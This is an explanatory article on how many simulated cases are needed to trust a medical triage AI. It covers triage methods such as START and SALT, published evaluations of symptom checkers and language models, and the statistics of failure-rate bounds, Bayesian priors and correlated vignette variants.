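# How Many Simulated Cases Are Enough to Trust a Medical Triage AI

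## What triage systems do and how simulated cases test them

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it in emergency departments, ambulance crews do it at the scene of a crash, and people at home do a rough version of it when they decide whether a symptom can wait. Software is now used in all three settings. Before anyone relies on it, developers or outside researchers usually test it on simulated cases, which are invented or reconstructed patients presented as text, data, a manikin or an actor. Most such tests use a few dozen to a few hundred cases. Whether that is enough depends on what the software has to do and what the testers want to conclude.

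### Three settings

The usual triage tool at home is a symptom checker, a website or app that takes a lay person's symptoms and returns possible diagnoses and advice on whether, how soon and where to seek care. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, call this advice self-triage and consider it arguably the tool's most useful feature. Researchers often sort this advice into three levels: emergency, non-emergency and self-care.

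Triage in an emergency department determines which patients can wait. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). The index runs from level I, for the most critically ill patients, to level V. A nurse assigns the level based on the patient's vital signs and an estimate of how many kinds of tests and treatments the patient will need.

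A mass-casualty incident is an event with more casualties than the available staff and equipment can treat at once. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), the report of a US expert committee, describes a shift in such events from seeking the best outcome for each patient to seeking the best outcome for the greatest number. Triage decisions also depend on the resources available. The committee notes that 30 victims with 4 ambulances is a different problem from 30 victims with 16 ambulances.

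### One casualty through START

The most widely adopted method for such scenes is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) lists the START steps and gives sample casualties, including a 70-year-old man with a crushed leg.

The responder first asks whether the man can walk. If he could, he would get a green tag and the assessment would end. He cannot, so the responder checks his breathing. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder opens the airway, then assigns a red tag if breathing starts and a black one if it does not. This man takes 22 breaths a minute; more than 30 would make him red. The responder then checks circulation by feeling for a pulse at the wrist, or by pressing on the skin and timing how long the colour takes to return (capillary refill). A missing pulse or a refill time above two seconds means red, and his refill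 takes one second. Finally, he obeys a simple command, so his tag is yellow. If he had been taking 32 breaths a minute, with everything else the same, he would have been red. Testers use the term "variant" for a case repeated with one or more details changed.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines four colour categories in its *START Adult Triage Algorithm*. Red, or immediate, is for casualties who need medical attention within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive. Yellow, or delayed, is for those with serious injuries that are unlikely to get much worse over several hours. Green, or minor, is for the walking wounded, and black is for those unlikely to survive given their injuries, the care available, or both.

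The 2008 committee proposed SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) as a US national guideline. Responders first shout for casualties to walk or wave, and use their responses to decide whom to assess first. They then take quick measures, such as stopping heavy bleeding, before choosing a tag. SALT reserves black tags for the dead and adds a grey tag for living casualties whom the available resources probably cannot save. Responders should revisit grey tags as help arrives.

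### Undertriage and overtriage

The reference answer is the urgency category that testers treat as correct for a case. Undertriage means assigning the patient a less urgent category than the reference answer, and overtriage means assigning a more urgent one.

| Reference answer | System output: red | System output: yellow | System output: green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | correct | undertriage | undertriage by two levels |
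| Yellow | overtriage | correct | undertriage |
| Green | overtriage by two levels | overtriage | correct |

The black category fits awkwardly into such a grid because the casualties in the worst condition are treated last. Giving a black tag to someone who could have lived is the most serious kind of undertriage.

Undertriage mostly harms the patient whose care is delayed, and the delay can be fatal. Overtriage uses staff and equipment on someone who could have waited, which tends to harm others further down the queue, as Wunderlich (2023) explains in *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm*. *Mass Casualty Triage* cites a synthesis of earlier evidence in which patient outcomes worsened almost linearly as overtriage rose. When people seek triage advice at home, overtriage does less harm, often just causing a needless trip, but many such trips crowd an emergency department.

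Human triage is an imperfect baseline. Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and estimated that nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. According to *Mass Casualty Triage*, a comparison of START tags with outcomes for 132 patients after a 2002 train crash in the United States showed overtriage of 49% and undertriage of 2%.

These figures depend on hindsight, because Sax and colleagues used the treatment each patient went on to receive as the standard, which the nurse could not have known at the door. A reference answer can also come from a panel of physicians or from strict application of a rule such as START, and the choice matters. Wunderlich simulated ten people injured in a pile-up. One had severe injuries but could still walk, so START classified that person as green. Wunderlich's own model, which ranks casualties by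 how long they would survive untreated, put the same person second in line. The patients were artificial and the model unproven, so the example cannot show which was right. But software that copied START perfectly would score 100% against a START answer key while sending this person to wait with the walking wounded. The 2008 committee found no accepted measure of a correct triage decision in a mass-casualty incident.

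### The kinds of system under test

Some triage systems are statistical risk scores, formulas that turn measurements into a number. The Sacco Triage Method, a proprietary system already on the market when the 2008 committee met, computes a treatment priority from physiological signs and the community's resources. Wunderlich's model is also a risk score, though it remains a proof of concept. Once someone has entered the measurements, a program can run such a formula on thousands of cases in a single batch.

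Language models read free text instead, which makes them far more flexible but harder to predict. The wording of a case can affect the result, and Kopka and Feufel point out that the same input may produce different outputs. Patients already use these models. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that gives triage advice.

Sensor and robot systems assess casualties from a distance. Teams in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, build these systems with drones and ground robots. The systems must find casualties and measure their breathing or pulse before they can triage them. A written case that supplies "22 breaths a minute" doesn't test whether a system can find the casualty or take that measurement.

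### How a test runs

The common design for testing symptom checkers dates from 2015, when Semigran, Linder and colleagues published *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. They compiled 45 vignettes, or short written cases, from textbooks and other medical sources. Fifteen called for emergency care, 15 for a non-emergency visit and 15 for self-care. Two physicians judged each case independently and then discussed their disagreements. An unrelated researcher entered the cases into 23 symptom checkers, and the team counted how often the advice matched the level of care each case called for. It matched in 57% of 532 triage evaluations, including 80% for emergencies and 33% for self-care cases, so the tools erred heavily towards caution. The scores are out of date because the tools predate today's language models, but researchers still use the design.

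Kopka and Feufel's framework follows the same outline but makes the steps stricter. Evaluators first state the intended use and the population, then draw cases from real patients in the same proportions as they occur in that population. Two panels of physicians agree on the reference answers. At least two people enter every case, choosing "not sure" when the vignette lacks a detail, and the advice most of them receive counts as the output. The evaluators then report accuracy overall and for each level of urgency, along with measures of safety and the tendency to overtriage.

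One of the framework's steps looks risky in a safety test. It removes cases on which success does not track overall performance, and it lets evaluators remove cases that no tool solves. This ranks the tools more cleanly, but a case that every tool gets wrong may be the one a hospital most needs to know about. Kopka and Feufel do allow evaluators to keep such a case if it is clinically plausible and physicians can solve it.

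With language models, much of this process is automated. Hagiwara and colleagues had one model write the cases. Software then checked that the vital signs were medically plausible, led to the intended START tag and matched the description. Each model under test received a description and a prompt telling it to act as a doctor at a stadium bombing, and had to return one of four categories in a fixed format. The prompt explained the categories but left out START's steps, even though the reference answers came from those steps.

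Three physicians could not tell the generated cases from human-written ones, and models that did well on one kind generally did well on the other (a correlation of 0.92 across six models). Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that the generated cases are a trustworthy proxy. That may be true for ranking models, but scores were much higher on the generated cases. Claude Opus 4 got 66% of 54 human-written cases right and averaged 92% on generated sets of the same size and mix, while GPT-3.5 scored 57% and 85%. Neither set can show which score is closer to performance at a real scene. Adding more cases of one kind would make the score on that kind more precise but would not close the gap.

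### From written vignettes to live actors

Written vignettes are cheap and repeatable, but too tidy. Clinicians usually write them after the fact, knowing the diagnosis and test results that a patient at home would lack, and select the relevant facts in advance. Some researchers use real cases instead. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used cases that people had reported to regulators as triage errors, and found the symptom checker accurate in 91% of them. Even in these cases, someone had already questioned the patient to get the story.

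A simulated conversation restores some of that work. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models 475 simulated conversations between nurse and patient, a few turns at a time, and asked for an ESI level at five points in each. They measured agreement with the reference answers by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large errors are penalized more than small ones. All six models did worse than they did on completed records. The best reached 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on the same conversations, a gap that a test using only finished vignettes would not have shown.

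But simulated patients have their own limits. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two patient-facing tools in 40 cases with a simulated patient. The simulated patient could not answer "not sure" to one of the tools, though real patients often give vague answers. The exchanges were also entirely in text, so they did not test how the tools work for people who read poorly, speak another language or are too ill to type.

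Unlike patients in either of these formats, Wunderlich's 82,277 artificial trauma patients get worse while waiting. Each follows a curve in which the body compensates for a while, then declines steadily, then fades towards death, at a pace set by injury severity and initial vital signs. The modeller has to assume the shape of the curve, because nobody can ethically observe injured people without treating them. Test results on these patients therefore depend partly on that assumption.

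Other virtual patients appear in a headset, and a responder can walk up to them and examine them. *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation of Tools for Mass Casualty Incident Triage* (Nelson, Gabbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with five patients in ten minutes, one from each SALT category. A participant who noticed the pattern could work out the last patient's tag by elimination.

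Their larger version uses twenty live actors in a derelict building after a simulated fertilizer explosion. The actors add noise, movement and obstruction, but a healthy actor cannot lower his own blood pressure, so a facilitator follows each responder and reads out the values. This works for human responders, but a remote sensor pointed at the same actor would detect a healthy pulse.

Live exercises can also make one patient's care depend on another's. In a mock building collapse that the University of British Columbia staged for 58 trainee doctors, one actor had instructions to lose consciousness and "quietly bleed to death" unless someone applied a tourniquet. Intensive care ran out of room, and a woman kept interrupting the command post to look for her son. Event scenarios like this one simulate an incident with many casualties, limited resources and changing conditions, but they require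 a lot of preparation. This one-day exercise took ten months to plan.

### The usual scale

Cost is one reason most tests use vignettes and stay small. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a five-year follow-up to the 2015 audit, again used 45 vignettes, this time on 22 apps. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) used 50. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes* (El-Osta, Webber and colleagues, 2022) used 139, which six people entered into one symptom checker. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), from researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, collected 960 responses from 60 vignettes under 16 conditions. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a systematic review, covered ten studies that used between 27 and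 214 patients or vignettes.

Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 cases for practical rather than statistical reasons. One evaluator can write and enter that many in a reasonable time, and earlier studies managed it. Kopka and Feufel acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence on the best number, and say that ideally a power analysis (a calculation of how many cases a test needs to detect a given difference) would set it.

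In the 2015 results, the best single symptom checker gave the right triage advice in 78% of its cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 91%, so the tool could be anything from mediocre to rather good. That estimate pools all levels of urgency, but fatal errors are concentrated among the emergencies, and the set held only 15 of those. If a new system got all 15 right, we would still need to know how often it might fail real emergencies, and how much testing it on 150 or 1,500 emergency cases would narrow that range.

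## What a given number of test cases can prove

A system may be unsafe even if it correctly triages 15 out of 15 critical patients (those whose reference answer is the most urgent category). A system that undertriages one critical patient in ten has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of getting through all 15 without a miss. If it undertriages one in twenty, the chance is 46%.

The standard calculation asks how bad the system could be before a clean run became implausible. Call the true undertriage rate p and the number of cases n. Each case comes out right with probability 1 − p, so all n come out right with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

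p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, here 95%. For 15 cases with no failures, it is 18%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

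| Clean cases | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many cases, and a single miss raises the bound.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate lies below the bound, which also depends on what we had reason to believe about the system before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that these two kinds of confidence mean very different things, although people base decisions on both.

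### Only the critical cases count

The n in the formula is the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred. Suppose a test has 300 cases, 60 of them critical, and the system gets all 300 right. The developer can claim an overall error rate below 1.0%. But the system could have undertriaged a critical patient only in the 60 critical cases, so the bound on that error rate is 4.9%. With the same mix of cases, lowering that bound to 1.0% would take about 1,500 cases in total.

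Drawing cases in their natural proportions, as Kopka and Feufel recommend, means a test needs more cases to include enough emergencies. If 5% of users had an emergency, a test would need 6,000 cases to include 300 emergencies. Testers who care mainly about dangerous errors therefore tend to include a larger share of critical cases than occurs in real use.

### From a rate to an incident

In a mass-casualty incident with 100 critical casualties, a system that undertriages 1% of such patients will miss one on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the true rate were 4.9%, which a test on 60 critical cases with no misses cannot rule out, we would expect about five misses, and the chance of no misses would be under 1%.

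To have a 95% chance of missing none of the 100, the AI needs a true miss rate of about 0.05%. Showing that by testing would take roughly 5,800 critical cases without a miss.

These calculations assume that the system misses each casualty independently of the others. If one cause, such as smoke in front of a camera, made the system miss many people at once, the average could still be one miss per hundred casualties, but most incidents would have no misses and a few would have many.

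The upper bound is also deliberately pessimistic, and someone planning for an incident may want a best guess instead. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives one for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. Counting cases instead of hours, a system that has handled 60 critical cases without a failure has about a 38% chance of handling the next 100 without one. This is far better than the worst case, but a failure is still more likely than not.

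### When the test finds failures

Most real tests find some failures, and the Clopper-Pearson interval extends the reasoning above to any number of them. To find its upper end, we raise p until the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer falls to 2.5%. To find its lower end, we reduce p until the probability of seeing the observed number or more falls to 2.5%. The range between them is the two-sided 95% interval. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve, which works badly when failures are few. With no failures, the upper end is about 3.7/n, a little higher than the rule of three's 3/n because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on that side.

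The health company Verily used this interval when it tested its Personal Health Assistant, a tool that talks to patients about their symptoms and advises them how soon to seek care. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers locked one version of the tool, built on a small OpenAI language model, before the test. They generated 800 synthetic cases, half of them urgent, from a published manual of telephone-triage protocols for nurses, using the manual's rules to define urgency. A patient simulator then talked with the tool about each case, giving details only when asked.

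The team assigned five physicians to every case. The physicians chose a level of care without seeing the tool's advice, and their most common choice became the reference answer. Ties generally went to the more urgent level. The team removed 26 duplicates and two patients under 18, which left 772 cases. The physicians had judged 406 of these urgent.

The team set a limit in advance for each kind of error. The tool passed only if the upper end of the interval was below the limit, which is stricter than requiring the observed rate to be below it.

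| Error | Cases | Observed rate | 95% interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent undertriage | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6% to 9.8% | 5% | failed |
| Non-urgent undertriage | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2% to 23.2% | 15% | failed |
| Overtriage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0% to 14.7% | 30% | passed |

The tool undertriaged 28 urgent patients. It recommended a non-urgent appointment for 27 of them and home care for the other. The cautious symptom checkers of 2015 had instead overtriaged patients.

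The interval for urgent undertriage runs from just below the 5% limit to nearly twice that limit. The true rate is probably above 5%, but the test did not prove it. Verily could not claim a rate below 5% either, and the team's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. That seems right to me for a tool that tells people whether to go to hospital.

Comparing the 6.9% with the 3.3% of patients whom Californian nurses undertriaged is little help in judging whether the tool or the nurses did better. Sax and colleagues counted undertriage as a share of all patients, while Verily counted it as a share of urgent patients only. They also used different reference answers.

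### How often a good system would fail

With 406 urgent cases, the tool could have missed at most 11 and still proved that it met the 5% limit. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss 11 or fewer only 1.6% of the time, which is within the 2.5% that the rule allows. It would miss 12 or fewer 3.1% of the time, which is too often. Eleven misses in 406 is 2.7%, so the tool's observed miss rate had to be about half the limit to prove that its true rate met it.

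A test like this often fails a system that is good but not excellent. The probability that a test passes a system that meets the standard is called the test's power, and it depends on how far the system's true miss rate is below the limit. With 406 urgent cases and a 5% limit, a system with a true miss rate of 2% would pass 88% of the time. At 3% it would pass 44% of the time, and at 4% about 11%. Failing a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that a system misses more than 5% of urgent patients, unless the observed rate is also high, as it was here.

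Patwardhan and colleagues planned for about 71% power across all three criteria together, whereas many trial designers aim for 80% or 90%. A tool as good as they assumed would have had about a 29% chance of failing at least one criterion. The test would need a little over 1,000 urgent cases, about two and a half times as many as Verily had, to give a system with a true rate of 3% a 90% chance of passing the urgent criterion alone. If the true rate were 4%, it would need about 4,600.

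A system can pass a smaller test, but only if it is nearly perfect or lucky. Under Verily's rule, 72 urgent cases with no misses would have been enough. A system that truly misses 3% of urgent cases would manage that about 11% of the time. So a small test with a strict rule protects patients reasonably well against a bad system. The main drawback is that decent systems will often fail, and their developers won't know whether the system or the size of the test was at fault.

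### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

By the rule of three, we need three million cases without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in a million. Engineers working on aircraft software ran into the same problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years, and even with 10,000 copies running at once they would expect to wait 114 years.

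Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a command and control system, where engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. As engineers remove them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and each repair improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

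Self-driving cars brought the argument to a wider audience. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers, who were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. They used the zero-failure bound, with miles in place of cases, and got 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving.

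That figure only sets an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. By the same arithmetic, measuring a 1% undertriage rate to within 20% of its value requires about 96 misses, or about 9,600 critical cases.

The number of years depends heavily on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, accepted the arithmetic but asked why there should be only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, but they would be driving on public roads before anyone had shown they were safe.

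Triage software is much easier to test in one respect. Nobody demands a failure rate of one in a billion from it, and a few hundred cases without a failure can support a rate of 1%, or a few thousand a rate of 0.1%. Triage also resembles an exception that Butler and Finelli allow. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second, so even a tiny chance of error per input adds up over a flight. But if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could show that it meets the same one-in-a-billion standard in little more than a year. Patients arrive at an emergency department minutes apart, and software can run through simulated ones far faster than that.

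Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which may take much longer than producing it. At five physicians per case, as in Verily's test, 3,000 critical cases would need 15,000 judgements. Testers can avoid this by using a rule such as START to generate the reference answers, but then the test measures only agreement with that rule.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisited an argument they had first submitted about 20 years earlier. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of tests was less often the obstacle than doubts about the test equipment and the reference answers. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had never proposed one, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence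 its developers can afford to collect.

I think the old argument matters for triage in two situations. The first is when a tool is used at large scale. A consumer tool that handled a million emergencies with an undertriage rate of 0.1% would undertriage a thousand of them. The second is when a condition is rare. A condition that makes up one in a thousand emergencies might not appear at all in a test of 3,000 cases, and if it appears three times, three correct answers are almost no evidence of how well the tool handles it.

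### Adding what was known before the test

The zero-failure bound uses only the test results, even though anyone who builds a triage system has some reason to think it might work. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the results. But a full Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can honestly supply. When a test produces no failures, the choice of these probabilities can determine the conclusion.

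Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a target failure rate ε that the designers aimed for, and a probability θ, held before the test, that the system meets that target. Many different sets of beliefs fit those two numbers. The method then picks the set that gives the least favourable conclusion. After n clean cases, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, where p is larger than ε, is at least

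θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The numerator is the probability that the system met its target and passed the test. The second term in the denominator is the probability that the system missed its target but still passed. This term assumes a failure rate just above p, where a failing system is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one.

Suppose a developer designs a triage system to undertriage 0.1% of critical patients and wants to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1%. The number of critical cases the system must triage without undertriaging any depends on the prior belief about that rate.

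| Belief before the test that the rate is 0.1% or lower | Clean critical cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Not used (zero-failure bound) | 299 |

In the first row, a system that met its target would get through 83 cases without a miss 92% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 1% would do so 43% of the time. That difference is modest and raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the confidence was there before the test. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. The 275 million miles fall to 69 million with a 90% prior belief that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rise to 476 million with a 10% belief.

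The reply to the older argument is therefore only as strong as the prior evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for this evidence, including simulated operation, checks on the parts of the system that engineers can verify, and the record of earlier systems that went through the same checks. Such a record is hard to build. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That chance reaches 90% after eight successes in a row. In the triage example, a success means a system with an undertriage rate of 0.1% or lower, and demonstrating that rate for each of the eight systems would take about 3,000 critical cases with no undertriage or a long record of use. The eight systems would also have to resemble the new one, and there is no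 accepted measure of similarity for software. I doubt that any developer of language-model triage has a record like this yet.

A simple safety layer looks more promising. A few lines of ordinary code could force a red tag whenever a casualty breathes more than 30 times a minute, whatever the language model recommends. Engineers can check such code almost completely. Zhao and colleagues have a similar arrangement in mind for cars, with a simple backup system that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. But the triage version protects only patients whose danger shows up in the measurements it checks, and only when those measurements are correct.

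The method has two other limits. It never supports a claim stronger than the designers' own target, however long testing continues without a failure. It also requires much more testing once a failure appears, because a failure conflicts with the prior belief that the system is close to perfect. In Zhao and colleagues' driving example, if one death occurred during testing, the cars would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of well under half the human death rate with the 90% prior belief. An assessor who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. Tests of triage software usually find failures, as Verily's did, so the reductions in testing shown in the table may seldom be available. Researchers are still extending the method, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes as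 preliminary its use on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories much as triage software does.

### What every figure assumes

All the numbers so far, Bayesian or not, assume that the test cases are a random sample of the patients the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable in one setting than in another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one to the other. Including extra urgent cases does not by itself break this assumption, as long as testers report the undertriage rate among urgent patients separately. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that this rate can change if the kinds of urgent case differ. Verily's urgent cases included 142 with neurological symptoms and three with sore throats, earaches or similar complaints. A clinic with a different mix could see a different rate even if the tool behaved the same way.

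The reference answers also have to be right. When the rate we want to measure is around 1%, a few wrong reference answers can double it or hide it.

The system must also stay the same, which is an easy condition to break without noticing. Suppose a system misses one case out of 300. The developer corrects the fault, runs the same 300 cases again and gets a clean result. The table at the start of this section would give a bound of 1.0%, but that bound doesn't hold because the developer changed the system to fit those cases. The correction may also have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

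Replacing the underlying language model is a much bigger change than a single fix. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to new versions by asking how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the triage example with 83 clean cases, an assessor who was certain of this could carry over the whole result. One who was 99% sure would need about 24 more clean cases on the new version, and one who was 80% sure would need about 218. The 218 cases are far more than the original 83 because the assessor's 90% belief was about the old version and gives only weaker, indirect support for trusting the new one.

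Finally, the formulas assume that the cases are independent, so that each one gives the system a fresh chance to fail. If a test designed like Mount Sinai's, with 960 responses from 60 vignettes, found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% if we counted responses and 5% if we counted vignettes.

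## Why the number of test runs can overstate the evidence

Sixteen variants of one vignette usually provide less evidence than sixteen unrelated vignettes because the variants share most of their clinical details. Suppose a system underrates an asthma attack because the patient can still speak in full sentences. Changing the patient's sex or race leaves that detail in place, so the system will probably make the same mistake again. If it gets the first variant right, it will probably get the other fifteen right too, so those answers add little evidence. If a system makes no errors in 960 responses to variants of 60 vignettes, the upper bound on its failure rate therefore usually lies between the bound for 960 independent cases and the bound for 60.

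### How much a variant adds

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are for variants of the same case. It is 0 when results from variants of one case are no more alike than results from unrelated cases, and 1 when all variants of a case give the same result.

Suppose each case has m variants and a single result has variance σ². If the results were independent, their average would have variance σ²/m. Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of variants, so the variance of the average becomes

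[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would provide the same amount of information. With 16 variants and a hypothetical ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, so 960 runs provide about as much information as 113 independent cases.

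| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size of 960 runs | Approximate upper bound if that many cases were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 960 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 384 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 113 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 66 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 60 | 4.9% |

Writing more variants of each case soon adds little evidence. With 60 cases, the effective sample size can't exceed 60/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same case. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 120. A hundred variants of each case would make 6,000 runs but provide only as much evidence as 119 independent cases. The tester would get slightly more evidence from running 120 different patients once each.

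A test with no failures gives no estimate of ρ, because the results are identical both within and between cases. A cautious tester should therefore count distinct cases rather than runs.

Variants are still the right way to test whether a particular detail changes the answer. Comparing two versions of the same patient, one with the detail and one without, removes all the other differences between patients. The same design can be efficient for detecting an effect of race even when it is an inefficient way to estimate how often the system misses emergencies.

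### Two conditions behind the 52%

The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health used variants for both purposes. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues ran it from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after OpenAI launched the product. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory values.

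The team then made 16 versions of each vignette, covering every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether there was a misleading remark about how serious the problem was, and whether there was an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance. The team ran each version once, in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

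Three physicians set the reference answers. Half the vignettes were "clear" cases with one correct level, and half were "edge" cases where either of two adjacent levels was acceptable. The study's supplement breaks down the clear cases.

| Reference answer | Scenarios | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 8 | 128 | 35% | 65% overtriaged |
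| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% undertriaged |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 10 | 160 | 77% | 22% overtriaged |
| D: emergency department | 2 | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% undertriaged |

Errors were most common at the two ends of the scale. Overtriage was fairly mild, since ChatGPT Health sent none of the A cases to the emergency department. Undertriage of emergencies drew most of the attention and came from two scenarios. The system undertriaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in 5 of 32.

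If all 64 responses were independent, the 95% interval around the 52% failure rate would run from about 39% to 64%. But the four vignettes had 13, 15, 5 and 0 failures out of 16 responses each. A standard estimate of ρ from those counts is about 0.6, which means the 64 responses provide roughly as much information as six independent cases. Three failures in six cases would give an interval from 12% to 88%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the four vignettes describe only two patients.

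The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health had a serious failure mode. The physicians considered an asthma case an emergency, but ChatGPT Health repeatedly told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, after mentioning the warning signs in its explanation. But we can't estimate from two conditions how often it would miss emergencies in general.

According to the published peer review file, one of the journal's reviewers questioned in a first report whether four emergency vignettes could support the main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the small number limited precision but that the failures were unambiguous. They added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no undertriage in 128 responses. In the second report, the reviewer concluded that the system seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper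 had first suggested. The reviewer also objected to the headline number of tests, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations leave its output unchanged.

Pooling the original and additional emergencies would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192 responses), mostly because the team chose classic emergencies for the additional cases. The team also ran those cases on 27 January, possibly on a different build of the product, so the pooled figure isn't a better estimate of the real-world rate.

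The public accounts left out most of this, including the fact that the undertriage figure came from two conditions. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, reported undertriage in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, put it at over 50% of cases.

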